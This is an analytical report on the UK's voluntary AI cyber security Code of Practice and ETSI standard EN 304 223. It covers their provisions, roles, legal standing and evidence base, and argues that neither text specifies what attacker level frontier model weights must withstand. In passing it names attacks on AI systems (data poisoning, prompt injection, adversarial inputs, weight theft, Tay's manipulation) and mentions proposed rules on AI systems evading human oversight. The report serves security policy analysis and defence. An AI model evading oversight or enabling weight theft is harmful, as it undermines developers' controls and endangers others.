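# The UK AI cyber security code of practice and the ETSI baseline standard: security requirements that name no attacker

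## What the Code and the ETSI standard are

In January 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* ("the Code"), a voluntary set of security measures for organisations that build or run AI systems. It has 72 numbered provisions under 13 principles. A provision with the word "shall" is a requirement for anyone who claims to follow the Code, and one with "should" is a recommendation. Most provisions apply to Developers, who create or adapt an AI system, and System Operators, who deploy it. One company can be both.

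ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, then took over the text. It issued a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and a European Standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. The European Standard is titled *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

The Code and the standard cover every AI system intended for deployment, from a retailer's shopping chatbot to the most capable language model in the world. They exclude systems that academics build purely for research. Neither document describes the attacker a Developer must be able to stop. That gap matters most for systems containing something a determined attacker would want to steal, most obviously a model's weights.

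### Model weights, and two ways to write a requirement

A modern AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program combines them with whatever a user types in. Training a leading model takes months and a great many specialised chips, but anyone with access to the weights can copy them like any other large file. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the filters, account checks and monitoring that the developer puts around its own service. They can also train it further so that it stops refusing requests, and the developer has no way to recall the copy.

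Theft of model weights is a worry for frontier developers (companies training models at or near the most capable level of the day) that keep their weights private, but not for developers that publish them. The British government has begun a research programme on the problem. When it asked for views on secure AI infrastructure in January 2026, it called AI models an attractive target for sophisticated attackers and listed model theft among the worst outcomes, according to the technology trade association techUK (2026).

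A rule can protect such a file by listing measures, such as keeping an inventory, restricting access, logging what users do and testing before release. If everyone in scope has to take the measures, whatever their size or risk, the list is a baseline. An auditor can check a baseline fairly easily, since each measure is either in place or not. But a company can have every measure in place and still not know whether a particular attacker would get in.

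The alternative is to name the attacker that a system must withstand. Under the American rating system for safes, for example, a safe rated TL-15 must hold out for fifteen minutes against someone working on its door with common tools. Computer security can use attacker levels, which group attackers by skill, money, time and access, from lone amateurs to the best-funded states. RAND, an American research institute, has used this idea to build a five-step scale for the security of AI model weights, running from SL1 to SL5. Such a requirement is harder to verify, since a company can't have a hostile state test its defences, but it commits the company to a result.

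Some of the Code's provisions name attacks, but none specifies the level of attacker that systems must withstand, meaning who mounts the attack and with what resources. Provision 3.1 (5.1.3-1 in EN 304 223) lists data poisoning, which means slipping malicious examples into the training data, and two techniques for working out what that data contained. Provision 2.2 (5.1.2-2) requires that systems withstand "adversarial AI attacks". Only provision 5.4.2 (5.2.1-4.2) mentions model weights. Under it, where weights or training data could be confidential, "Developers shall put proportionate protections in place", but DSIT does not specify what the protections should be proportionate to.

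Provision 3.1 calls for threat modelling, which means writing down who might attack what, by which route and with what effect. A useful threat model has to name some attackers, but the company chooses them, so two companies can follow the same text and choose very differently.

### From guidelines to European Standard

The text is based on the guidelines for secure AI system development that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published in November 2023 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and other partners. DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* says agencies from 18 countries endorsed the guidelines, while the Code gives the number as 19 international partners.

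That call for views ran from 15 May to 9 August 2024 and contained the first draft of the Code. The draft already proposed baseline requirements for "all AI technologies", so the decision to have one list for everybody was made before the consultation and kept afterwards. The government held 12 workshops and received 123 responses. According to the slides in NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, 80% of respondents supported the approach, 11% opposed it and 9% did not know. Support for the individual principles ran from 83% to 90%. The respondents were a small, self-selected group that included five governments and a number of trade and membership bodies, so I would not read these figures as a poll of the companies that would have to implement the requirements.

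After the consultation, DSIT revised the stakeholder groups and added a thirteenth principle, on disposing of models and data at the end of their life. It also commissioned an implementation guide, because respondents most often asked for help putting the Code into practice. DSIT published the final Code on 31 January 2025 and planned to take the text to ETSI as the basis of a global standard.

ETSI's committee on securing AI completed TS 104 223 on 15 April 2025, and ETSI (2025) announced it eight days later as a way to raise the security of "all AI systems". Turning a specification into a European Standard also requires a ballot of national standards bodies such as the British Standards Institution (BSI). Writing as a DSIT official in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, Hall describes that process as the route to a "consensus baseline". The approval procedure opened on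 8 September 2025 and ended on 8 December, the day ETSI adopted EN 304 223.

Adoption of the standard gave national bodies until 31 March 2026 to announce it, and until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Estonia's edition took effect on 31 December 2025 and Slovenia's on 6 January 2026.

The provisions came through all this almost word for word, with changes to the numbering, a few cross-references and a few verbs. A change outside the provisions matters more in practice. TS 104 223 listed 21 outside documents as "necessary for the application" of the specification, among them the general information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and a software toolkit from the chipmaker Nvidia. In EN 304 223, ETSI moved all 21 to the informative references, which conformance does not require.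 To claim conformance, a company therefore has to consider only the 72 provisions and show, by a stated method of checking, that it meets every applicable "shall" provision.

### The companion documents

Four further documents belong to the family.

| Document | Goes with | What it is for | State |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK implementation guide | The Code | Examples of how to meet each provision | Published January 2025 |
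| ETSI TR 104 128 | TS 104 223 and EN 304 223 | The same job, for the ETSI text | Published May 2025 |
| ETSI TS 104 216 | EN 304 223 | How to assess whether a system conforms | Still in preparation in the first half of 2026 |
| ETSI TR 104 159 | EN 304 223 | Applying the principles to generative AI, including deepfakes and misinformation | "Upcoming" in January 2026 |

John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, wrote the UK's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* for DSIT, and officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each draft. The guide works through four scenarios: an organisation that builds a chatbot on someone else's model, a mid-size firm that adapts an open model to detect fraud, a technology company that sells access to its own large model, and a small organisation that develops an open one. The third is the closest to a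 frontier developer, and the guide lists model theft among the threats. Companies need not follow its examples and may meet a provision in another way.

The UK guide was also the starting point for ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025), which goes through the provisions one at a time and gives examples for each. Because it is a technical report, it cannot add requirements, and the verbs ETSI defines for it do not include "shall".

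Neither guide covers how to verify conformity. Sotiropoulos left that out deliberately, reasoning that standards bodies have their own process for it. TS 104 216 is meant to cover it, and EN 304 223 already refers readers there for guidance on evaluating systems. But in a 2026 parliamentary answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government said it was "now working to produce" the document. The standard therefore had no agreed test for its requirements for at least its first months.

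In May 2026, BSI also published a draft of a different European standard on AI cybersecurity, *BS EN 18282 Artificial intelligence* (2026). The two are easy to confuse because they cover similar subjects, but following EN 304 223 is not evidence of meeting EN 18282.

### Legal standing

The Code has no legal force of its own. DSIT defines "shall" as a requirement "for the voluntary Code", so the word binds only those who choose to follow the Code. Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) classes it as voluntary guidance, along with two other cyber security codes that DSIT published in 2025.

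National standards bodies have to adopt EN 304 223, but adoption does not oblige companies to follow it. Under EU law, a company that follows a "harmonised" European Standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. EN 304 223 does not appear to be harmonised. The catalogue entry for the Estonian edition, from the national standards body EVS (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations. The standard cites the EU's AI Act only to match up roles; for example, a Developer can be a "provider" under the Act.

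A contract can bind a supplier to the requirements it specifies, even where the law does not impose them. Hall expects companies to cite the standard in supplier requirements and procurement. The Code also encourages this in provision 2.7 (5.1.2-7), under which a Developer or System Operator that works with an external provider should make sure that the provider follows the Code too.

It is less certain whether any UK law or government-wide procurement rule now requires compliance with either document. Neither the Code nor the standard names one, and the government has relied on persuasion. In March 2026, for instance, DSIT's *AI cyber security training project* (2026) covered virtual workshops to support adoption of EN 304 223. The Chambers guide interprets a government plan as a move towards using standards, procurement and product regulation as levers, which would be the natural way to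 introduce a requirement. An individual public tender may also require compliance, even though the documents are described as voluntary, so bidders need to check its terms.

The Code and the standard also remain two separate texts. When DSIT (2025) published the Code, it promised to update the Code and the guide to mirror ETSI's versions. Nearly a year later, techUK wrote in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) that the update was still coming "soon". In May 2026 the government's page for the Code, DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), showed no change since 31 January 2025 and still included the promise. Any later change should appear in the page's update history. Since the provisions hardly differ, the main effect of the delay is that readers have to translate between two sets of numbers. Responsibility for the Code may have moved since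 then, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that by October 2026 the cyber minister sat in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

The government is preparing new law on AI threats, but the baseline is not its focus. On 12 October 2026 the government announced that it would consider protections against these threats through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which concerns essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) cover identifying and reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, and AI systems that evade human oversight. A week later the government tabled an amendment on AI cyber incidents, with secondary legislation and a consultation with industry to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves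 to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. If ministers want to give the baseline legal force, they could do so through that secondary legislation.

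## What the 72 provisions ask for, and of whom

Nearly every provision assigns its task to a named role, so a company has to know which roles it holds before it can tell what it must do. DSIT defines five roles.

Developers can be individuals or organisations, and the role covers adapting a model as well as creating one. It therefore includes many companies that would not call themselves AI developers, such as an insurer that trains a published model further on its own claims data. System Operators deploy a system in their own infrastructure, or do so for someone else under contract. Data Custodians control permissions for the data a system depends on and look after the data's integrity. One system can have several Data Custodians. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system. Affected Entities are people and other technologies that the system can affect indirectly, even if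 they never interact with it.

Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians have almost all the duties. End-users have one, under provision 5.4, to protect sensitive data against unauthorised access, and Affected Entities have none.

A frontier developer usually trains the model, serves it to customers and controls the training data. That makes it a Developer, System Operator and Data Custodian at once, so all 49 provisions that contain a "shall" can apply to it. Ten of the 49 require action from the Developer alone, eight from the System Operator alone and one (2.5) from the Data Custodian alone. The other 30 apply to several roles together, to organisations in general, or to whoever the context suggests. The frontier developer's business customers are often System Operators too, because they build its model into their own products. When they are, its duties to pass information to System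 Operators extend to them.

Provision 5.4.2, on model weights, is one of the ten that apply only to Developers. A cloud company that runs another company's model under contract is a System Operator and may well hold a copy of the weights, but 5.4.2 applies to it only if it also adapts the model. It still has to secure its own assets under 5.2. The Developer "should" make sure that its cloud contracts support compliance (6.6).

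DSIT's table of examples lists an organisation that creates AI for in-house use as a Developer only, although under the definitions it would also be a System Operator. It is safer to follow the definitions, because several requirements, including the one to keep logs, apply only to System Operators.

### What the scope leaves out

The exclusion for academic research is narrow. DSIT describes the excluded systems, in brackets, as ones "which are not going to be deployed". A broad reading of those words could also exclude models that a frontier developer trains but never means to release, which someone might want to steal. A reading that covers only academic research fits better, since the sentence is about academics. Provision 5.4.2 also has no condition about deployment. A model that a company uses only internally is in scope on either reading, because in-house use counts as deployment.

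DSIT says that AI Vendors, companies that offer models or components but play no part in developing or deploying them, are also "not likely to be in scope" of the Code. It expects its codes on software and on cyber governance to cover them instead.

ETSI did not carry this exclusion into EN 304 223. When it announced the earlier specification in April 2025, ETSI listed vendors among the businesses that the requirements would serve, and ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes the standard as setting minimum requirements for everyone in the AI supply chain. But none of the five role definitions fits a company that only sells, and a company without a role has almost nothing to comply with. In practice, the two documents probably have the same effect on such a company. A buyer who wants a reseller to protect the models it handles would do better to write that into the contract.

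### How the provisions divide

A provision counts as a "shall" below if any part of it contains the word.

| Phase | Principle | Provisions | With a "shall" | Only a "should" | Clause in EN 304 223 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5.1.1 |
| Design | 2. Design for security | 9 | 8 | 1 | 5.1.2 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats, manage risks | 7 | 5 | 2 | 5.1.3 |
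| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5.1.4 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 7 | 6 | 1 | 5.2.1 |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5.2.2 |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5.2.3 |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5.2.4 |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | 6 | 2 | 4 | 5.2.5 |
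| Deployment | 10. Communicate with End-users and Affected Entities | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5.3.1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5.4.1 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5.4.2 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5.5.1 |
| | Total | 72 | 49 | 23 | |

Four of the 49 (2.7, 3.1, 3.2 and 8.1) also contain a "should", so only part of each is a requirement.

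The share of provisions that are requirements varies by subject. In Principles 5, 6 and 7, which tell companies to put protections and processes in place, 17 of the 19 provisions are requirements. In Principles 9 and 12, which cover testing the system and monitoring it afterwards, three of the ten are. A company that claims to follow the Code must therefore do much more to set up its defences than to find out whether they work.

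A provision's ETSI number is the clause in the last column, then a hyphen, then the part of its Code number after the first point. Provision 12.2 becomes 5.4.2-2, and 9.2.1 becomes 5.2.5-2.1. ETSI's clause 5.4.2 is the principle on monitoring, while the Code's 5.4.2 is the provision on model weights, so a contract that cites "5.4.2" without naming the document could mean either.

### Design

Principle 1 is about training. All staff have to keep up with AI-related threats, the training has to suit each person's job, and engineers need instruction in secure coding for AI. The content needs regular review, which Sotiropoulos takes to mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk.

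Under Principle 2, a company deciding whether to build an AI system must document the problem it wants to solve and the system's security risks (2.1). Developers must keep an audit trail covering models, datasets and prompts (2.3). Anyone who uses an outside component must assess its risks (2.4), and a system that connects to other systems may have only the permissions it needs (2.6).

Provision 2.2 contains the most demanding verb in the Code, requiring AI systems to "withstand" adversarial AI attacks. DSIT defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, and adversarial AI as techniques that exploit weaknesses in the way AI systems work. Neither definition covers someone who breaks into a company's network and copies a file of weights, so 2.2 offers little help against theft.

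Principle 3 comes closest to addressing who might attack. Provision 3.1 requires Developers and System Operators to analyse threats and manage the risks. It recommends, with a "should", that the analysis include regular reviews and cover AI-specific attacks. Its three examples of these attacks all concern the training data. Model theft is not among them, though the words "such as" leave room for it.

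Companies have to repeat the exercise whenever they add or change a setting, at any stage of the system's life (3.1.1). Developers must also manage the risk from unneeded functions (3.1.2), for example when a model can handle images as well as text but the product uses only text.

Under Provision 3.1.3, System Operators may weigh several considerations when choosing their controls, including the cost of implementation "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". An operator can therefore decline a control because it costs too much, if that fits the amount of risk it has chosen to accept. Two operators facing the same threat can make opposite decisions and both meet the provision.

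Under 3.2, a Developer must tell System Operators about any AI security threat that it can't resolve, and System Operators must tell End-users. A frontier developer with its own chatbot has to do both. An obvious candidate for such a threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Giving details, such as the threat's likely impact and what users can do about it, is only a "should". DSIT also recommends getting assurance from outside parties that manage AI security risks (3.3) and reviewing infrastructure continuously "according to risk appetite" (3.4).

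The provisions on human oversight in Principle 4 are recommendations, except for 4.3, which is a requirement. If a company counts human oversight as one of its controls against a risk, it has to build and maintain the technical measures that make the oversight work.

### Development

Principle 5 starts with an inventory of all assets and how they connect (5.1), because a company that doesn't know how many copies of a model it has, or on which machines, can't protect them all. Provision 5.2 covers processes and tools to track, authenticate and secure those assets and manage their versions. System Operators have to adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI systems (5.3) and should be able to restore a known good state (5.3.1). Everyone has to protect sensitive data (5.4), and those who handle data and inputs have to check and clean them (5.4.1).

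Principle 6 covers the machines and networks around the model. Under 6.1, Developers and System Operators "shall evaluate" their access controls and "identify appropriate measures" to secure models, data, training pipelines and APIs (the interfaces through which other software uses a model). The provision does not require them to implement those measures. A company still can't safely stop at identifying them, because 5.2 separately requires processes and tools that secure its assets.

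Provision 6.2 requires Developers that offer an API to outsiders, as most frontier developers do, to apply controls that mitigate attacks through it. DSIT's example is a limit on how fast anyone can query the model. Sotiropoulos's guide gives the example of a limit of "X requests per minute per user" for a company that sells access to its own large model. He leaves X for the company to fill in. A general guide could hardly specify it, since the right number depends on how many accounts an attacker can open and how long they are prepared to wait.

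Under 6.3, development and model tuning need their own environments, with technical controls that keep them separate and give each person the least access the job requires. DSIT's stated reason is to keep non-public training data out of other environments. Weights can't be confined in the same way, because the servers that answer users have to load them. Under the remaining requirements, the company has to publish a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities (6.4), and write and test plans for incidents and recovery (6.5).

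Principle 7 deals mainly with what a company brings in from elsewhere, and it is the only long principle without a purely optional provision. Developers and System Operators must follow secure software supply chain processes (7.1). A System Operator that picks a poorly documented or poorly secured model must be able to justify the choice in documentation (7.2), put mitigating controls around the model and assess its risks (7.2.1), and share that documentation with End-users (7.2.2). A company that plans to use a released model must rerun the evaluations itself instead of relying on the publisher's results (7.3). System Operators must also tell End-users before updating a model (7.4).

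Under Principle 8, which covers record-keeping, developers document the system's design and the plans for maintaining it (8.1), and record where public training data came from and how they used it (8.2). When they pass model components to others, they publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, so that recipients can check that nobody has altered it (8.1.2). The hash does not protect against copying, because a stolen copy has the same hash as the original.

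Principle 9 requires Developers to ensure that everything they release has been tested as part of a security assessment (9.1), and System Operators to test before deployment with the Developer's support (9.2). DSIT does not set out what the tests should cover or what counts as passing. Provision 9.2.1 recommends that companies "should use independent security testers" with skills relevant to their systems, but because this is not a requirement, a company whose own staff did all the testing can still claim to meet every requirement. Sharing the findings with System Operators (9.3) and testing again after a major update (11.2) are also recommendations.

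### Deployment, maintenance and end of life

The three later phases contain only 15 provisions in total. In the deployment phase, Principle 10 requires System Operators to explain to End-users how the system will use and store their data, give them guidance that includes the system's limits and likely failures, and tell them about security updates. Helping users and Affected Entities through a security incident is recommended ("should") rather than required (10.3).

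Principle 11 requires Developers to supply security updates and patches where possible, and System Operators to deliver them. Developers also need a plan for cases where no update is possible (11.1.1). These cases may be more common with trained models than with ordinary software, because there may be no single faulty line of code to correct.

Under Principle 12, System Operators "shall log system and user actions" to support compliance, investigations and the repair of vulnerabilities (12.1). They "should analyse" the logs for anomalies, security breaches and unexpected behaviour (12.2), which is a recommendation rather than a requirement. Monitoring the model's internal states (12.3) and its performance over time (12.4) is also recommended.

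A company can therefore meet the requirement by storing logs that nobody opens until something has visibly gone wrong. That may be enough for an attack that breaks the service. But stealing a model's weights doesn't interrupt the service, because the company keeps its own copy. The company may never discover the theft unless a person or software monitors the access records. Sotiropoulos suggests automatic alerts for unusual access to proprietary weights, but only as an example of how to meet 5.4.

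Principle 13 has two provisions, both requirements. A company that transfers or shares ownership of training data or a model must involve the Data Custodians and securely dispose of the assets (13.1). A company that retires a model must securely delete "applicable data and configuration details" (13.2). That wording does not mention the model itself, which may still be worth stealing after it is retired. Weights are data in the ordinary sense, so a careful company would delete them or keep protecting them as before, but it is unclear whether 13.2 covers them.

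### Provision 5.4.2: the one about weights

Several provisions protect model weights indirectly, through inventories, access controls and separate environments. Provision 5.4.2 protects them directly, and begins "Where training data or model weights could be confidential ..." The conditions "could be confidential" and "proportionate" are both loose.

The provision applies only where something "could be confidential", and DSIT does not define "confidential". The ordinary meaning is information that its owner has reason to keep from others. Under that meaning, the provision clearly covers a company that sells access to a model and keeps the weights private. It does not cover a company that has published its weights, though it did before publication if the company was keeping them private. It may also cover a bank that trains a public model further on customer records, because someone might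 be able to recover some of those records from the weights. Because the wording is "could be", a realistic possibility is enough, and nobody has to prove that the weights are secret.

However, the test depends on secrecy, not on what the model can do. Weights that would help someone build a weapon and weights that forecast sales both meet it if their owners keep them private.

"Proportionate" decides how much protection the Developer owes. DSIT leaves open what to measure it against, and there are at least four candidates:

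- what the weights are worth to the company
- the harm that a thief could do to other people with them
- the skill and money of the people likely to try
- what the protections would cost

A model's commercial value can be very different from the harm it could cause. A small company might have a model that is worth little commercially but could do serious damage in the wrong hands.

Other parts of the text lean towards the company's own interests. Provision 3.1.3 refers to cost and corporate risk tolerance, and 3.4 refers to risk appetite. In the guide's entry for 5.4.2, Sotiropoulos lists the dangers as unauthorised access, intellectual property theft, exposure of confidential information, data breaches and regulatory non-compliance. Those are mostly losses to the owner or to people whose data is in the model. He treats misuse of AI models as outside the guide's scope, though he notes that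 some of the same controls would reduce it. A Developer could still count the harm to outsiders, and a conscientious one would. But a Developer that counted only its own losses could reasonably defend that reading of the text, which is a large part of why the provision may not be enough for the most capable models.

On protections, the guide's entry only refers back to the examples for 5.4. For a company selling access to its own large model, these include encryption, multi-factor authentication and access based on job role. Under 5.2, the guide goes further and suggests keeping the weights in isolated storage, in a separate enclave.

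### Where an attacker appears

The word "attacker" occurs once in the 72 provisions, in the example in 6.2, where a rate limit is meant to restrict "an attacker's ability to reverse engineer or overwhelm defences to rapidly poison a model". The example includes the attacker's method and goal but not their skill, budget or patience. A limit that stops a student with one account may only slow down an organisation with ten thousand accounts.

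Provisions 9.4 and 9.4.1 go a little further and identify a type of person, the Developer's own customers. They recommend that Developers check that a model's outputs don't let System Operators or End-users reverse engineer non-public parts of the model or the training data, or gain unintended influence over the system. DSIT did not describe how capable these customers might be. The definitions at the back of the Code refer to "an adversary" in the same general way, as whoever carries out the attack.

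### The three texts compared

ETSI (2025) edited the provisions when it turned the Code into TS 104 223, and did not change them between TS 104 223 and EN 304 223. Most of the edits are small repairs, such as replacing "may" with "can" in 8.3 and adding a missing "against" in 13.1. Provision 5.4.2 is word for word the same in all three documents.

A few differences could matter to someone deciding which text to cite:

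- ETSI's definition of a System Operator also includes whoever is responsible for a system's ongoing maintenance. A contractor that maintains a model but did not deploy it has duties under the ETSI texts and arguably none under the Code.
- In 2.7, the document that outside providers should follow is the Code in DSIT's version and the ETSI document in ETSI's.
- The Code's End-users include "UK consumers", and ETSI's include consumers anywhere.
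- ETSI defines "adversarial attack" but dropped the Code's broader entry for "adversarial AI", which makes a narrow reading of 2.2 slightly more likely.

ETSI also added two cross-references that seem to be the wrong way round. Provision 5.4, on protecting sensitive data, now refers readers to clause 5.2.3 for details on securing data, but that clause is about the supply chain. Provision 5.4.1 refers them to clause 5.2.2 for provisions on open source, but that clause is about infrastructure and contains nothing on open source. Both references would make sense if the two numbers were swapped. The slip was in the April 2025 specification and is still in the European Standard.

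## Why the government wrote one baseline for all AI systems

DSIT explained the Code's scope in its May 2024 call for views and in the response it published with the final Code in January 2025. It deliberately included frontier AI and expected a separate law to deal with the few companies that build it. Much of the case for a single baseline depends on that law, which does not yet exist.

### Why frontier AI is in scope

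In paragraph 1.9 of the UK government's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*, DSIT wrote that security is "an essential component underpinning all types of AI", so the scope covers all AI technologies, "including frontier AI". This is a weak argument on its own, because every AI system needs security but they don't necessarily all need the same amount.

DSIT gave a better reason in the introduction to the draft Code, where it argued that much of an AI system's complexity lies outside the model and that AI systems also depend heavily on data. A customer-service chatbot, for example, is a model plus the code that passes it questions, the database where it looks up orders, the user accounts and the rented servers. An attacker can get in through any of these, and they are much the same whether the model is small or the best in the world. Researchers who later reviewed the field for DSIT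 reached a similar view. Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research* quotes their lead author, Edward Austin, as saying that the cyber security of AI "goes beyond the models themselves".

DSIT also limited the work to cyber security risks *to* AI. It left out safety and cyber risks *from* AI, which other parts of government were handling. Stealing a model's weights is a risk to AI, but the thief can then use the model to attack somebody else, which is a risk from AI. A team that works only on risks to AI will tend to see weights as confidential property, and provision 5.4.2 treats them that way.

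### The commissioned research

DSIT commissioned four studies. Two reviewed existing publications. Peter Garraghan of the security company Mindgard collected 45 distinct recommendations from 67 sources, and Queen's University Belfast analysed 415 publications, only 28% of them from industry. The other two studies, a risk assessment and a business survey, are more relevant to the question of scope.

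Grant Thornton, a consultancy, and Manchester Metropolitan University wrote the risk assessment, DSIT's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024). They reviewed academic papers and government and industry reports up to 10 February 2024, listed 32 vulnerabilities by phase of a system's life, and marked each as coming from AI, ordinary software or both. DSIT's summary of the research for the call for views begins with the finding that vulnerabilities and threats are "broadly similar" across AI technologies.

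That finding is the main evidence for a single list, but it is hard to check because the tables sort vulnerabilities by phase and don't compare types of system, such as chatbots, fraud detectors and face scanners. The researchers also declined to rank the vulnerabilities because they thought any ranking would be subjective, so a reader can't tell which ones matter most or to whom.

The assessment also collected examples of attacks. Its summary gives the number as 23, but the table has 22, which is also the figure in the call for views. Researchers, security testers and companies' own red teams (staff who attack a system to test it) account for 17 of the 22. Only five had hostile or unknown authors:

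- a man in California who used wigs and stolen identities to get past an identity check and claim at least $3.4 million in benefits
- two people who fooled a Shanghai tax office's facial recognition, in a fraud worth $77 million
- users of the forum 4chan, who taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse
- an unknown person who slipped a malicious package into a test version of PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit
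- an unknown person who flooded a malware-sharing site with altered samples

None of the descriptions mentions a state. In two of the examples, researchers copied a model. A Brown University team rebuilt OpenAI's GPT-2 from published information before the company had released the full version, and a Berkeley group imitated commercial translation services by sending them queries. None of the 22 examples involves breaking into a company and stealing its model weights, the attack that should worry a frontier developer most. The lack of a public case in early 2024 is weak evidence that nobody was trying, since a victim may not notice the theft and has little reason to announce it.

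"Model stealing" is one of the 32 vulnerabilities, and the researchers noted that insecure storage and weak access controls can make it easier. The consequences they listed are all losses to the owner: financial loss, other people's access to proprietary technology, and loss of competitive advantage.

The researchers invited 17 organisations to interviews to test the findings against practice, and seven took part. Five were Grant Thornton clients, including a bank, a newspaper and a pension fund manager, and two were outside experts. Only the bank had deployed AI in its own systems beyond standard tools such as Copilot. None of the clients had a plan for responding to an attack on an AI system.

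The business survey, DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), was larger. IFF Research telephoned 10,924 British businesses in January and February 2024 and completed interviews with 350 that used AI or planned to, which is 3% of the firms it called and 16% of those that gave a definite answer. Among the 239 firms already using AI, 47% had no security practices specifically for AI and 13% did not know whether they had any.

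DSIT relied heavily on the 47% figure. In the foreword to the call for views, the minister, Viscount Camrose, presented it as the share of "organisations who use AI", without IFF's warning that the results do not represent businesses as a whole. The figure may also overstate the problem, because among firms without AI-specific practices, or not planning any, 10% said their general security already covered AI and 14% said they used AI for nothing sensitive. But 29% of the firms that had such practices or planned them couldn't say what they were.

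The survey covered adopters of AI, not frontier developers, so it can't show how well a company like OpenAI protects its model weights. The 350 firms had mostly bought their AI ready-made, and the product they named most often was ChatGPT. More than a third had fewer than ten staff.

The survey also supports DSIT's wish for a public list of security requirements. Of all 350 firms surveyed, 39% expected no particular security features in the AI products they might buy, and another 33% were unsure. Sellers have little reason to spend money on security that buyers don't ask for. A public list gives buyers something to ask for, and it works best when it is short and the same for every product.

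### What the consultation did and did not settle

DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025) shows that 116 of the 123 respondents answered the question that drew the 80% support mentioned earlier, so the 11% who were opposed were about 13 respondents. Organisations made up 68% of respondents. Of the 72 that gave a location, 54% had their headquarters in the UK and 26% in North America.

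DSIT asked whether respondents agreed with writing a voluntary code and then building a global standard on it. It did not ask directly whether the same requirements should apply to every AI system. The 80% agreement therefore shows support for a code and a standard, but is poor evidence of support for a uniform one. Respondents could object to the scope in their comments, but DSIT did not report that as a common theme.

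Opponents often argued that the world did not need another standard, or that the government should make the requirements mandatory at once. DSIT also asked about the alternatives it had rejected. Of the 98 who answered, 64% agreed with its analysis and 20% disagreed, and those who disagreed often wanted mandatory rules. DSIT replied by pointing to the scale of support for its own plan, which is a fair political reason but doesn't answer the argument for mandatory rules.

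DSIT also asked about additional risks, "such as those linked to Frontier AI". Of the 99 who answered, 46% raised some, and frontier AI risks were a frequent theme. DSIT said that its risk assessment already covered many of these risks and that quite a few others were out of scope. It used the answers to rewrite the Code's introduction and to check the provisions in workshops with the NCSC.

Of 107 respondents, 45% thought the draft had enough detail, 32% thought it had too little and 23% did not know. DSIT called the 45% a "majority" when it explained why it would not add sub-provisions. Even among the satisfied respondents, the most common request was for more detail.

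### Light rules, small firms and agreement abroad

DSIT repeatedly said that it left things out of the Code because it did not want to be "prescriptive". For instance, it removed the draft's requirement to review security training every six months, along with every other fixed period in the principle on training. A principle without numbers stays usable for longer as the technology changes and costs less to follow.

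Cost mattered most for small firms. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about financial and other effects, 62% expected such effects, though very few gave figures. DSIT commissioned the implementation guide with small and medium-sized companies particularly in mind. The cost to small firms is a good reason to keep the minimum low, but it doesn't explain why a company that spends enormous sums on training a model should face the same minimum.

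The government also wanted other countries to agree on a baseline. It chose ETSI because industry has a large role there, ETSI publishes its standards for free and the process is usually fast. It put off regulation and a certification scheme partly because it thought international consensus on the requirements had to come first. Consensus is easier to reach on measures that most companies already accept, which again favours a modest list.

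The government had also taken this approach in 2018, when it published a voluntary code for consumer devices that connect to the internet, such as cameras, doorbells and baby monitors. ETSI turned that code into a specification in 2019 and a European Standard, EN 303 645, in 2020. Parliament then passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, and since April 2024 it has been illegal to sell such devices in Britain with the same default password on every unit. Makers must also provide a way to report vulnerabilities and say how long they will supply updates. These rules cover only a small part of the original code. The AI Code has moved faster from voluntary code to specification to European Standard, but it has not become law.

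The precedent of EN 303 645, ETSI's standard for consumer devices, fits most AI products well. Criminals who hijack cameras usually do not care which cameras they get, so they try common passwords on millions of devices and take over those where one works. Raising the minimum security of every device defeats many of these attacks. ETSI said that the standard was aimed at elementary attacks on basic design weaknesses and did not focus on prolonged or sophisticated ones. A thief who wants the weights of a particular frontier model cannot switch to an easier target, because only one company has them.

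DSIT accepted that greater risk calls for more security, and planned to provide it through a set of codes. The Cyber Governance Code is for every organisation that uses digital technology, and the Software Code is for those that make software. More specific codes, including those for AI and app stores, add to these. DSIT expects organisations covered by the AI Code to follow the governance and software codes as well. In the call for views, the government describes this "modular approach" as moving from baseline advice to advice for particular products and fields, because of "the increasing risk and evolving threat landscape". Some respondents found the number of codes confusing.

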